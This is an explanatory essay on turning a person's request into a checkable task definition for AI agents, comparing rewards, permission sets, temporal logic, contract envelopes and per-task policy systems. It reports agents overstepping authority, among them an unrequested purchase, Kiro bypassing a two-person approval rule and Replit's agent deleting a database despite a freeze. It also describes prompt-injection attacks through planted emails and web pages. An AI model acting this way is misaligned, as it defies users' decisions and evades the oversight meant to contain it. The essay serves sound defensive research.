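# Translating a human's intent into a formal task definition, and the gap that remains

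## From a request to an authorised task

An AI agent is a computer system that acts on somebody's behalf. It reads a request, works out the steps and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a mailbox, a payment card or a command line. For Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, an AI system counts as an agent if it takes in information about its surroundings, decides partly by itself what to do about it, and works toward goals that its user has set. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the system does between one moment of human involvement and the next. For example, an agent may send an email that a chatbot would only draft for the person to send.

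Giving an agent a task also gives it some power to act in the user's name, such as by spending money, deleting files or writing to people. Requests rarely state how much power the user means to grant. One way to set the limits is to translate the request into a formal task definition, which states the authorised task precisely enough for a program to check the agent's actions against it, and then block any action that falls outside it. Engineers can aim to guarantee that the agent stays within this definition, but the definition only approximates what the person meant. Even with that guarantee, the agent may therefore be allowed to do things the person didn't want, or be blocked from doing things they did want.

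### Authority and competence

A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. The agent bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for about $31 and charged them to his card. The purchase itself was a bigger problem than the price, because he had asked only for information. Wang and colleagues, who analysed 695 documented incidents, classify the case as a "boundary violation", their term for cases where an agent reaches further or does more than the user asked.

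Competence is the ability to do a thing, and authority is the permission to do it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this permission a mandate, a revocable authorisation that settles what the agent is entitled to do on a person's behalf. An engineer who gives an agent write access to a disk makes it able to delete the files there, but that ability does not give it permission to delete them, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. Ability and permission nearly coincide for a tool built for a single job, but not for a general one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that the more general the interface, the less safe it is to infer authority from what is technically available.

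An agent can overstep without hurting anyone. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns the list but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. The emails turn out to be promotions, so she loses nothing important. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure, because the decision was Emily's and because staying within the assigned scope is the most basic duty of anyone who acts for another. OpenAI reached a similar view after one of its research models used funds without permission. In a report quoted in Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, it wrote that a model can put its own estimate of the harm in place of the account holder's consent.

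In tests by Zhang and colleagues, whether agents completed the task made practically no difference to how often they overstepped their authorisation. They did so in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task. Combinations of model and software that finished more tasks did not stay within bounds more often either. These figures don't show how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the tasks were developed from known cases of overstepping.

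People who work with agents seem to make the same distinction. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it, as well as whether the system allowed it. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

### Where errors enter

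This section distinguishes four things. The *intent* is what the person wants done and would accept being done, including what they never said. The *instruction* is the words in which they express it. The *formal task definition* is the checkable statement that a person, a program or a language model produces from those words and their context. The *trajectory* is the agent's behaviour, meaning the sequence of actions it takes in one task and what it observes after each. A 2018 post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind made an earlier, similar distinction. According to a summary by Analytics India Magazine, they separated an "ideal specification", the wishes of the people behind a system, from a "design specification", the one its builders actually use.

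An error can enter at each step, starting with the step from intent to instruction. A user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a person's files, to clean up their desktop, and a folder with roughly 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Wang and colleagues class the case as one of limited visibility, because the user could not see which files were going. But the request had already left out the most important information, which was what had to be kept. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for running software systems, found that the most harmful omission was failing to name the exact resource, which was the main reason agents acted on the wrong object or on too many objects. Agents could recover from vague wording about the goal when only one target fitted.

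Usually nobody has written a formal definition of the task. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that "Handle my travel" sets no spending limit, no acceptable airports and no rule on non-refundable tickets. Without a definition, the agent can by default do whatever its access allows. Amazon's agent Kiro had the job of fixing a bug and worked with an engineer's elevated access. Changes to live systems needed approval from two people, but Kiro got around that rule and knocked out a service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The engineer's permissions served as the task definition, and they covered far more than a bug fix needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a general weakness in existing schemes. They express permissions as calls to a programming interface, so they can establish that an agent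 may make a certain kind of call, but not that a particular call is part of the user's task.

The last step is from the task definition to the agent's behaviour. A company founder had placed a coding agent from the software firm Replit under an explicit freeze on code and actions. The agent deleted his production database anyway, then reported that it had done so without permission. The rule was right and covered the case, but it was stated only in words, and evidently no mechanism outside the agent blocked the commands. From here on, *enforcement* means such a mechanism.

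*Before the Tool Call* (2026) treats all cases as being like the Replit one. It argues that the gap between what agents can do and what they should do is a problem of authorisation, not of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people want). This is persuasive for the broken freeze, but not fully for the photographs. Enforcement could have saved the folder only if somebody had first worked out that it should be kept, and that is a question about intent.

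### Two sets and the gap between them

Sets make the problem exact. Take all the trajectories an agent could carry out in some setting. The *intended scope*, M, is the set of those that the person would accept as authorised. The formal task definition, F, whatever form it takes on paper, amounts to the set of those that it permits. The two can differ in two directions:

- *Over-permission*, F \ M: trajectories that F permits and the person would not accept.
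- *Under-permission*, M \ F: trajectories that the person would accept and F forbids.

Both together make up the *residual gap*, once translation and checking have done what they can.

These sets contain whole trajectories because single actions do not carry enough information. A company may allow an employee to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but forbid one person to do both in the same workflow. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) constructs a minimal pair that shows the same problem. In both trajectories, an agent assigned to diagnose a failed deployment issues a command that sends live traffic to the currently selected version of the software. In the unsafe trajectory, nobody has reviewed that version. A checker without memory cannot distinguish the two because it receives the same permitted command both times.

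The payment example comes from Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, who also work through a request that will serve as the running example: "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The sentence names no trip, no time and no price. Armesto and Kolb turn it into a definition that covers what the task means, which evidence the agent may rely on, what procedure it follows and what it may do on its own authority. A cut-down version is enough here. The agent may rebook the trip on any flight that

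- is domestic,
- is in the same cabin as the original booking,
- arrives before the meeting starts, and
- costs at most $200 more than the original.

F then contains the trajectories that end in such a booking. Suppose the meeting now starts at ten on Thursday morning. The agent finds a flight on Wednesday evening for $190 more. It meets all four conditions, but the traveller would have to pay for a hotel night she does not want. She would not have accepted it, so this trajectory lies in F \ M. Another flight leaves early on Thursday, lands with an hour to spare and costs $210 more. She would have picked it at once, but it exceeds the fare cap, so that trajectory lies in M \ F. With an ordinary hotel bill included, the Wednesday trip costs more than the Thursday one. The cap is a reasonable rule, but it limits only the fare, and she cares about the whole trip.

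Of the two errors, under-permission is usually easier to notice than over-permission. If an agent tries to book the $210 flight, the fare exceeds the cap, which in Armesto and Kolb's design triggers *escalation*, where the agent hands the decision back to the person. The $190 booking passes every check and leaves a clean log, so she finds out about it when she reads her itinerary.

Over-permission is also the fault that matters for a guarantee. "The agent never leaves F" implies "the agent never leaves M" for every possible trajectory only if F is a subset of M, meaning that F \ M is empty. A definition that permits nothing meets this condition, so the condition alone doesn't make a definition useful. A definition that permits everything has no under-permission but provides no safeguard. Any useful definition lies between these extremes and will usually have some over-permission and some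 under-permission.

M is an idealisation. Nobody can write the set down, and for some trajectories the traveller may have no view until somebody asks her. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) separates the question of whether an action stays within its budget, files and tools from the question of whether it does what the user wanted, and argues that the second has no definitive check. Intent is not a formally defined property, so any test against it yields a probabilistic estimate, and the same holds for tests against M. M is still useful because people who could never list it can often judge a single trajectory when they see it, as the traveller could with the hotel night.

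M does not always represent the intent of the person making the request. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that serves many users with conflicting goals, where permissions must sometimes work against what the current user wants. In that case, M represents the intent of the business that deployed the agent, and the customer's wishes count only within the limits of that intent.

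Other authors have names for parts of the gap, though they measure it against different standards. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) uses "intent-tool mismatch" for a tool call that standing policy allows but the user's current expressed intent does not. This is over-permission relative to what the user expressed, whereas M also includes what they left unsaid. Armesto and Kolb use "overclosure" for a permitted region that is too narrow, but they judge this by the institution's policy and the risk involved, and they note that a policy can authorise harmful things.

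### Limited orders in alignment theory

The hope that bounded tasks are safer than open-ended goals predates today's AI agents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a "genie", an AI that carries out orders, from a "sovereign", an AI that acts autonomously in pursuit of long-term goals. *Task-directed AGI*, from the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, develops the genie idea for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities in every area. It describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. The stock example, in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an AI that can paint all cars pink on request without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink-painted cars.

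Arbital gives several reasons why such a system might be easier to make safe. The system can query its user before and during the task, provided it recognises that a situation is ambiguous. It needs only as much power as the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The task also ends, though this helps only if the AI does not keep rating the outcome higher as it spends more effort. And it may be simpler to describe one task safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, than to describe everything people value.

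That last reason matters most here, because it amounts to claiming that M for a single task is easier to approximate than human values as a whole. Arbital says the difficulty might drop from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns of moral hazard, because a powerful system that does what it is told tempts its users for as long as they have it. An agent that stays perfectly within M does not protect against a person with bad intent.

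Even when an order is limited, someone still has to define the task. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Task identification problem*, describes this job as communicating the task to the AI and identifying which outcomes count as fulfilling it. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* widens the job to include the user's preferences about side effects, and adds that the user should be able to know that the AI has found a safe plan. In the rebooking case, the four conditions identify the task fairly well but miss a side effect, the hotel night.

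In a long exchange beneath the Arbital page, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, debated how much an AI must understand about its user to avoid such misses. Christiano doubted that a system could carry out instructions well without also being good at predicting its user, since what counts as harm depends on what the user would call harm. He argued that a system able to predict that much could also predict most of the orders, so people wouldn't have to be involved in every decision, which he expected to become impractical. Yudkowsky thought the two kinds of prediction differed greatly in difficulty. A cautious AI could provide a burrito on request even if it had no idea what people would think about the long-run effects of AI burrito-making on society. "Avoid needless side effects and report the large ones" might be far easier to learn than the whole of human value.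 He gave more than even odds that a sovereign would be much harder to build.

They also disagreed about how much harm a wrong prediction would do. Christiano expected mostly ordinary mistakes, while Yudkowsky feared that a powerful optimiser would find fatal plans that its user would approve by mistake. For a request as small as rebooking a flight, both seem partly right. The agent doesn't need a theory of the good life, but it does need to guess that the traveller would mind a hotel night that nobody mentioned.

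Formal guarantees do not supply that guess. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) bases a guarantee on a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that establishes that the system meets the specification given the model. For an agent with a task, the specification is F, and the result is a *relative guarantee* that, under stated assumptions, the agent stays within F, either with certainty or with a bounded probability of failure. The Wednesday flight satisfies such a guarantee. This leaves open what an agent's staying inside F shows about its staying inside M.

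## How an authorised task is written formally

The notation used to write F limits which trajectories F can tell apart. If the notation cannot refer to fares, F must treat a $190 surcharge and a $1,900 one alike, however well its author understood the traveller. Engineers have borrowed notations from reinforcement learning, access control and program verification, and have recently begun to design some specifically for agents.

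### Goals and rewards

A goal states what should be true at the end and leaves the means open. "The traveller arrives before the meeting starts" holds for some trajectories and fails for others, so it defines a set of trajectories. That set is very large, and includes trajectories in which the agent buys a first-class seat or invents a family funeral to get the airline to waive its change fee.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, the goal usually takes the form of a reward function. After every step, the function R assigns a number to the state before the action (s), the action itself (a) and the state after it. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

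R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An objective of this kind ranks all the policies an agent could follow, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) define an objective specification this way in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. The ranking has no cutoff below which a policy is unauthorised. If a designer deducts ten points for an unapproved purchase and the agent loses twelve by missing a cheap fare, the highest-ranked policy is to buy without asking.

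The standard reward function also depends only on the latest step. If the traveller approved a purchase three steps earlier, the reward cannot reflect that approval unless the state records it. A reward machine adds memory. It is an automaton with a finite number of internal states, such as "not yet approved" and "approved", and it switches between them when the relevant event occurs. The same purchase can receive a different reward in each state.

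How much this adds depends on how expressiveness is measured. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below linear temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, because reward machines cannot express requirements on infinite sequences. Subramani and colleagues, who compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, prove that each of the two can express tasks the other cannot. The results differ because the 2026 work compares which sequences of events an objective can pick out, while Subramani and colleagues compare which rankings of policies it can produce, and for ranking policies a graded reward carries information that a true-or-false formula lacks. The comparison of sequences matters more for authorisation, because F is a set of trajectories. However, the limitation on infinite sequences hardly affects a rebooking,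 because a rebooking ends.

### Permissions over actions and resources

Access control starts from the means an agent may use to carry out a task. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) distinguish *task scoping*, which specifies the actions or workflows an agent may perform, from *resource scoping*, which specifies the data, tools and services it may use or change. For example, "draft a financial report" is a task scope, and read-only access to one directory is a resource scope.

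Resources are usually discrete, so an administrator can list and group them, and ordinary software can enforce the list without AI. Tasks are often open-ended and hard to break down into a set of operations. South and colleagues therefore recommend structured resource permissions as the foundation, with natural-language task limits as additional guidance. Ibrahim and Li (2026) reach much the same view in *Overlaying Governance*. They consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent might need, and prefer to limit what it can access, for instance by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. Their permissions can also carry conditions, such as letting an email agent read a mailbox only while it operates inside the company network.

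This is practical, but it leaves out much of what the user wants. A resource scope for the rebooking would cover the booking record, the airline's reservation system and a payment card. It would keep the agent out of the payroll files but wouldn't separate a sensible ticket from an absurd one, because the agent buys both with the same card from the same airline. The unwanted eggs in the Operator case show the same weakness, because an agent can look up a price and place an order on the same website.

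Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a richer permission set. A scope is a tuple S = (R, A, D, X), where R here stands for resources:

- R contains the resources the agent may touch.
- A contains the types of action it may take, such as read, write or send.
- D contains the classes of data it may handle, such as public or confidential.
- X contains pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session.

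X, the unusual part, lists forbidden combinations of actions that are each permitted separately. For example, an agent allowed to read confidential documents and to send external email could leak the documents without exceeding either permission. If X contains that pair, the checker refuses the second action once the first has happened. Muruaga extends X to longer ordered sequences, because an agent could also read a document, write its contents somewhere else and send them from there. A separate declaration of intent lists the resources and actions that the current task needs, and can narrow R and A but not widen them.

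Muruaga tested the scheme on InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 attacks on tool-using agents, by working out whether the checker would block the attacker's tool call in each case. It would block all 544 attempts to steal data, but with a single pair removed from X, 39.9% of those attempts would get through. Somebody therefore has to think of every entry the list needs. In the domains tested, three to nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences were enough, so the work is manageable where the threats are known.

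The same test included 510 attacks that did harm directly, and 60.4% of them passed even with the full list. Each needed only one action of a permitted type, and the content of that action made it harmful. Muruaga leaves checking such content outside the scheme. The rebooking definition has the same limitation. "Purchase" is an action type and the airline is a resource, but "at most $200 more than the original" is a property of a particular purchase, and S = (R, A, D, X) cannot express it.

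### Rules over whole trajectories

Linear temporal logic makes it possible to write rules about order in general, instead of listing forbidden pairs. A formula is true or false of an entire trajectory, so it defines a set of trajectories directly. The rule "no purchase until approval" looks like this:

(¬purchase U approval) ∨ □¬purchase

- *purchase* and *approval* are atomic statements, each true or false at any given step.
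- ¬ means "not", so ¬purchase is true at every step where the agent buys nothing.
- U means "until". The statement on its left must hold at every step before the one on its right becomes true, and the one on its right must become true at some point.
- ∨ means "or".
- □ means "always", at this step and every later one.

The whole formula is satisfied if the agent either buys nothing until approval arrives or never buys anything. The second half is needed because U requires the approval to come eventually. With the first half alone, an agent that asks, gets no answer and doesn't use the card would violate the formula.

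The rule is still looser than it sounds. Once the traveller has approved one flight, the agent may buy that flight, a seat upgrade and a lounge pass. A further formula closes this gap:

□(purchase → ○((¬purchase U approval) ∨ □¬purchase))

Here → means "if … then" and ○ means "from the next step". After every purchase, the agent needs a new approval before it can buy anything else. But neither formula ties the approval to the item. She could approve the Thursday flight and the agent could buy the Wednesday one, because the atomic statement *approval* does not record what she approved.

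Rules for real agents have to refer to data. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system whose temporal rules can refer to the arguments and results of tool calls and to stored records. In one example, a shop's service agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the order exists and belongs to that customer.

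The example also shows how easily a precise rule can differ from the policy behind it. The shop's written policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but the printed rule accepts only the email lookup. On its own, this rule would reject customers whom the policy allows, which is under-permission. A second rule is too permissive. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the rule checks only whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card", so it would accept a gift card that isn't the customer's unless the refund tool makes its own check.

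Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated airline and retail service. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the rate of conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%. A perfect score is expected from a system that blocks every violating call, and it measures agreement with the rules as written. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2%, which is the more interesting result. It suggests that strict rules about order don't have to make an agent less useful, at least where a blocked call leads it to try a permitted one.

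Blocking can enforce only prohibitions. A program can block a purchase attempted before approval, because that one action would break the rule. The requirement that the trip eventually gets rebooked, written ◇rebooked, is just as easy to state, but blocking can't enforce it because no single action breaks it.

### The four-contract envelope

Armesto and Kolb's definition of the rebooking task combines several of these elements. They divide it into four "contracts", each covering a different question about what the agent may do.

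| Contract | Question | The rebooking task |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What does the request mean? | Identify the traveller, booking and destination. Arrive before the meeting starts. Keep the same cabin unless approved. If the meeting time is missing, ask. |
| Evidentiary | What information may the agent rely on? | The current travel policy, the current booking record and airline inventory less than 15 minutes old. Policy overrides preference. |
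| Procedural | By what method? | Retrieve the booking, check the policy, search for alternatives, hold a fare if permitted. Release the hold if escalation fails. |
| Institutional | On whose authority? | Act alone if the flight is domestic, in the same cabin and at most $200 dearer. Escalate for international travel, visa risk or a higher fare. Keep logs for 365 days. |

Each contract yields a yes-or-no test for a proposed action a, written σ for meaning, ε for evidence, π for method and ι for authority. With A as the set of available actions, the *deterministic delegation envelope* is

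D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

where ∧ means "and". Inside D the agent may act alone, and outside it must escalate or abstain. (A probabilistic version replaces the yes-or-no tests with a required level of confidence.) An action in this scheme has six components: the operation, its object, its content, the actor, the tool and the time. The envelope can therefore allow the agent to draft a message and forbid it to send the same words.

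A plain permission set has no equivalent of the evidence contract, ε. An agent that finds a $150 surcharge in yesterday's price list satisfies the fare cap but fails ε, because the price may no longer be available.

The full definition is also stricter than the simplified version used so far. Armesto and Kolb let the agent place a fare hold and draft a notification, but it needs approval before it buys a ticket. With the Wednesday flight at $190, the agent could hold the seat, and the traveller could object to the hotel night before anybody paid. The definition still misjudges the flight, but correcting the mistake means releasing a hold rather than cancelling a ticket. Armesto and Kolb also want the agent to ask when a fare comes close to the cap, but their formula doesn't include this condition, so a $190 surcharge passes the same way a $20 one does.

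D is a set of single actions, whereas F is a set of trajectories. In the payment example, drafting and approving are both in D, but the company forbids one employee from doing both in the same workflow. A program that checks only the approval would miss this violation, because the operation is permitted and the employee has the right role. To detect it, the program must also check who wrote the draft.

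For a sequence of actions, Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition G on the whole:

a₁ ∈ D₁ ∧ … ∧ aₖ ∈ Dₖ ∧ G(a₁, …, aₖ)

Every step must lie in the envelope that applies at that point, and the sequence must also satisfy G. G can cover ordering, separation of duties, accumulated risk and the conditions for undoing earlier steps. "No purchase until approval" would be one clause. Another could limit the total cost if the meeting moves twice and the agent rebooks each time for an extra $150. Muruaga's X works like a simple G that covers only action types within one session, so it would not stop an employee from drafting in one session and approving in another.

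Conversely, Armesto and Kolb note that a supervisor's approval of a whole workflow may authorise steps that nobody could take outside that workflow. The formula requires every step to pass, so it can accommodate this only if the envelope for each step already takes the supervisor's approval into account. How to write G for a given institution remains open. Armesto and Kolb's framework is conceptual, and they report no tests of it.

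### Judging conduct against an objective

All the definitions so far fix in advance what counts as permitted. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, instead define permission through the purpose of the task. Their framework has four steps:

1. A function H_p extracts an objective, o₀, from the user's prompt. It may be a sentence, a structured goal or a numerical representation.
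2. The objective must lie in a space O of objectives that the agent may pursue at all. A request for a bioweapon fails here, before the agent has done anything.
3. A function H_Tr takes the trajectory so far and returns 1 if it is consistent with o₀, and 0 if it is not.
4. A function H_a takes the next action, in the light of the trajectory, and returns 1 if it serves o₀, and 0 if it does not.

In their example, a user asks a cooking assistant to find a recipe and order the ingredients, and the assistant also adds a new skillet to the basket because the recipe recommends one. The trajectory has drifted from buying ingredients to buying equipment, so H_Tr returns 0. In another case, the user asks only for recipe suggestions, and the assistant switches on the microphone to pick up hints from conversation. It is still working on recipes, so H_Tr returns 1, but H_a returns 0 because a request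 for recipes does not authorise recording.

No list of permissions would catch the skillet purchase if the assistant may buy things from that shop. Judging actions by their purpose can catch it, which makes this the most expressive of the forms. It can also distinguish identical actions done for different reasons, such as deleting a file because the user asked for a clean-up and deleting it because a web page contained an instruction to do so.

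Siu and colleagues add to the four steps the requirements that instructions come from authenticated sources and that information flow only where permissions allow. In one of their cases, a recipe website contains an instruction for the assistant to pay with a particular card. They count obeying it as a violation, even though the purchase serves the task, because only the user should choose the card. Their formula doesn't enforce this, because it accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever H_a returns 1, which it already requires in any case. The source test therefore never rejects anything the rest of the formula would accept, and the purchase goes through unless the information-flow rule blocks it. Although Siu and colleagues are specialists in agent security, their definition can still permit something they say it should forbid.

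The functions H_p, H_Tr and H_a are *oracles*. Siu and colleagues use them to specify what a checker would need to know, without claiming that anyone can build them, much as cryptographers describe an ideal service that a protocol should imitate. A real checker has to estimate their answers. Whether an action "serves" an objective is a judgement about meaning, and no fixed procedure computes it. Developers can ask a language model to judge, but its verdicts may vary between runs and may be wrong when an attacker words the input to mislead it. Tracing which input caused an action is harder still because it depends on the workings of a neural network, and Siu and colleagues call this an open problem. They also leave open how good the approximations must be to support a guarantee.

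Rough approximations can help, but they can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. Two defences that check whether inputs or tool calls fit the task reduced successful attacks by 86% and 88%. Defences that only mark off outside text or repeat the user's prompt reduced them by at most 28%. But the defence with the 86% reduction also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69.0% to 41.5%, so it misjudged much legitimate work.

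Perfect oracles would not rule out the Wednesday flight either, because it serves the objective "get her to the meeting on time". H_Tr could return 0 only if H_p had already included her dislike of extra hotel nights in o₀, and the prompt doesn't mention hotels. The oracles also don't replace G. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that copies a sensitive file into a repository and later opens the repository to everyone. Each action may serve the task, but together they expose the file.

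### Expressiveness, checking and legibility

The forms differ in what they can express, in how reliably a program can check them, and in whether the user can read them.

| Form | Can express | Leaves out | Checking | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal or reward | What to achieve, and how much better one result is than another | Firm limits on the means | Yields a score, with no line between authorised and unauthorised | A goal is easy to read, reward values are not |
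| Permission set | Resources, action types, data classes, forbidden combinations | Purpose and content of a permitted action | Exact and fast | Good for short lists, poor for long policies |
| Temporal logic | Order and conditions over a whole trajectory | Whatever its atomic statements do not name | Exact for prohibitions | Poor |
| Four-contract envelope | Meaning, evidence, method and authority, with G for sequences | Whatever nobody wrote into a contract | Exact for fares and dates, a judgement for "visa risk" | Fair, field by field |
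| Objective with oracles | Whether conduct serves the task | Wishes that H_p does not extract | Approximate | The objective may be plain text, but the reasons for a verdict may be hidden |

The more fully a formal definition expresses what a person wants, the less reliably a program can usually check it. A program can determine with certainty whether a fare exceeds $200, which is a small part of what a traveller wants, but it can only estimate whether the flight suits her, which is nearly all of it. Combining forms of definition, as Armesto and Kolb do, allows the most exact test available for each part of a task, though every part makes the definition longer.

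South and colleagues warn that users reviewing a formal policy may overlook subtle errors, and that longer policies are harder to review. Natural language is much easier for a layperson to read, but terms such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and South and colleagues consider natural language too unreliable as the only safeguard.

Formal logic is less clear to readers than its reputation suggests. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports a multi-year study of misconceptions about linear temporal logic, which tested whether people could translate between formulas and English and tell whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. *STL* (2023), whose experiment included people without training in formal methods, concludes that temporal-logic specifications are not inherently interpretable to humans and that experts overestimate how readable they are.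 The traveller could confirm "at most $200 more" at a glance, but to confirm the approval rule she would have to notice that, without □¬purchase, an agent would violate the formula by waiting for a reply she never sends.

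## Turning a request into a formal task definition

The person making a request rarely writes F. In several recent systems, a language model writes a new F for each request. If the request is "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting", the model receives that sentence, a description of the tools the agent can call, a format for the rules and perhaps some context, such as the traveller's bookings or her company's travel policy. It has to infer which trip she means, when the meeting now starts and how much more she would pay. It outputs a set of rules that a program can check.

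Many details in the rules come from outside the sentence. The model can identify "the trip" if it has access to her bookings. The $200 cap may come from the travel policy, but without that document the model can only guess what travellers usually accept. How close F comes to M therefore depends on what the model can read and what its output format can express.

### A new policy for every task

Deleting an email is fine when the user wants the trash cleared and harmful when she wants a summary of her inbox. A fixed policy on deletion will be wrong in one of the two cases. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, therefore propose Conseca, a system that writes a separate policy for each request:

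1. A language model receives the request, the documentation of the tools, some example policies and *trusted context*, meaning information that the developer considers safe from tampering by outsiders.
2. For each tool call, the model states whether the agent may use it at all, what its arguments must look like and, in plain English, why.
3. An ordinary program compares every call the agent proposes with these rules. If it refuses a call, it returns the reason, and the agent can try something else.

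In the paper's worked example, a user named Alice asks her agent to "get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent". The trusted context contains usernames and email addresses. The resulting policy forbids deleting emails and allows sending them if the sender field contains "alice", the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject line contains "urgent".

This policy is both stricter and looser than Alice wants. If a colleague writes under the subject "Server down", Alice would want a reply, but a reply under the same subject line fails the third condition. The policy is too loose because it doesn't restrict the message body, so the agent could send confidential notes to anyone in the company as long as the subject line contains "urgent". The address pattern doesn't have to match the whole address either, so it would accept an outsider at "work.com.example.net".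 The rule's English explanation describes a narrower condition, that the recipient must be on the list of work users. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the explanation and the rule agree.

The model used the word "urgent" as a stand-in because it could not read the emails, which Conseca deliberately withholds. Anyone can send Alice an email, including an attacker attempting *prompt injection*, which is hiding instructions in material that a language model will read. If the model that writes the policy read her inbox, a planted message could cause it to write a rule that allows forwarding to the attacker. The checker would then enforce that rule like any other.

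The drawback is that the model must write rules for actions it cannot foresee. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", where the tasks are described only in the email. The rebooking has the same problem if the vendor announced the new meeting time by email, because the model then can't write a rule for when the flight has to land. Developers can tighten the policy by treating more context as trusted. For example, a model that may read the addresses on a monitored company domain can restrict the agent to one team's address instead of the whole domain. But an email address can be long enough to contain hidden instructions, so every addition also gives attackers another way to manipulate the model.

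Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Averaged over five runs, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Some of Conseca's refusals blocked ordinary steps that it should have allowed, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it.

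They also planted an email that told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one that asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. That exception is hard to call an error, because the request lets the senders of urgent emails influence what the agent does. The trial used only one planted message and 20 tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, so it shows that the idea can work but not how often the policies are right.

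### A quarter of a bank balance

Conseca's prototype compares arguments with fixed text patterns, but some requests have no fixed answer to compare with. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. With OAuth, the protocol websites commonly use to let an outside program act in a user's account, she would grant permission to make transfers. A narrower permission such as "transfers up to $500" would still be wrong, because the correct amount isn't known until Citi reports the balance.

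Their system, PAuth, derives the permitted call from the task itself. The user signs the text of the task, and each bank receives it along with a description of all the tools involved. At Chase, the translation then runs as follows:

1. A language model turns the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A checker tests whether the program obeys the restrictions. If it still fails after two retries, Chase treats the program as empty, which authorises nothing.
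3. Ordinary code discards everything in the program that has no influence on the transfer. Sharma and colleagues call the remainder a *natural-language slice*.
4. More ordinary code compiles the slice into rules for checking calls.

Written out in words, the slice for the transfer is:

- Let *bal* be the balance that Citi reports.
- Require *bal* > 1000.
- Permit a transfer of *bal* / 4 from the user's Chase account to Citi.

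If Citi reports $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301 or send the $300 to someone else, Chase asks the user. Citi signs the balance it reports, so a compromised agent cannot substitute another figure.

Only the first step uses a language model, and that model has no access to emails or web pages in which an attacker could plant instructions. As with Conseca, this protection has a drawback. If the user also wants the figure sent to the third address in her contacts file, the model can't look it up, so it inserts a placeholder that no real address can match, and the mail server has to ask her. The agent can avoid this interruption by looking up the address first and adding it to the task text, which she then confirms.

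Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and referred them to the user. With the original wordings, it let 71 of the 100 tasks run without asking the user anything. After the researchers rewrote the vague ones, it let all 100 run. One original task asked the agent to invite a new colleague to the chat service Slack and add her to the "necessary channels". The rewritten version gives her name, her email address and the two channels. Whoever rewrote it already knew what the user wanted, so the perfect score applies to translating complete instructions. Sharma and colleagues assume an unambiguous task and treat ambiguity as a separate problem.

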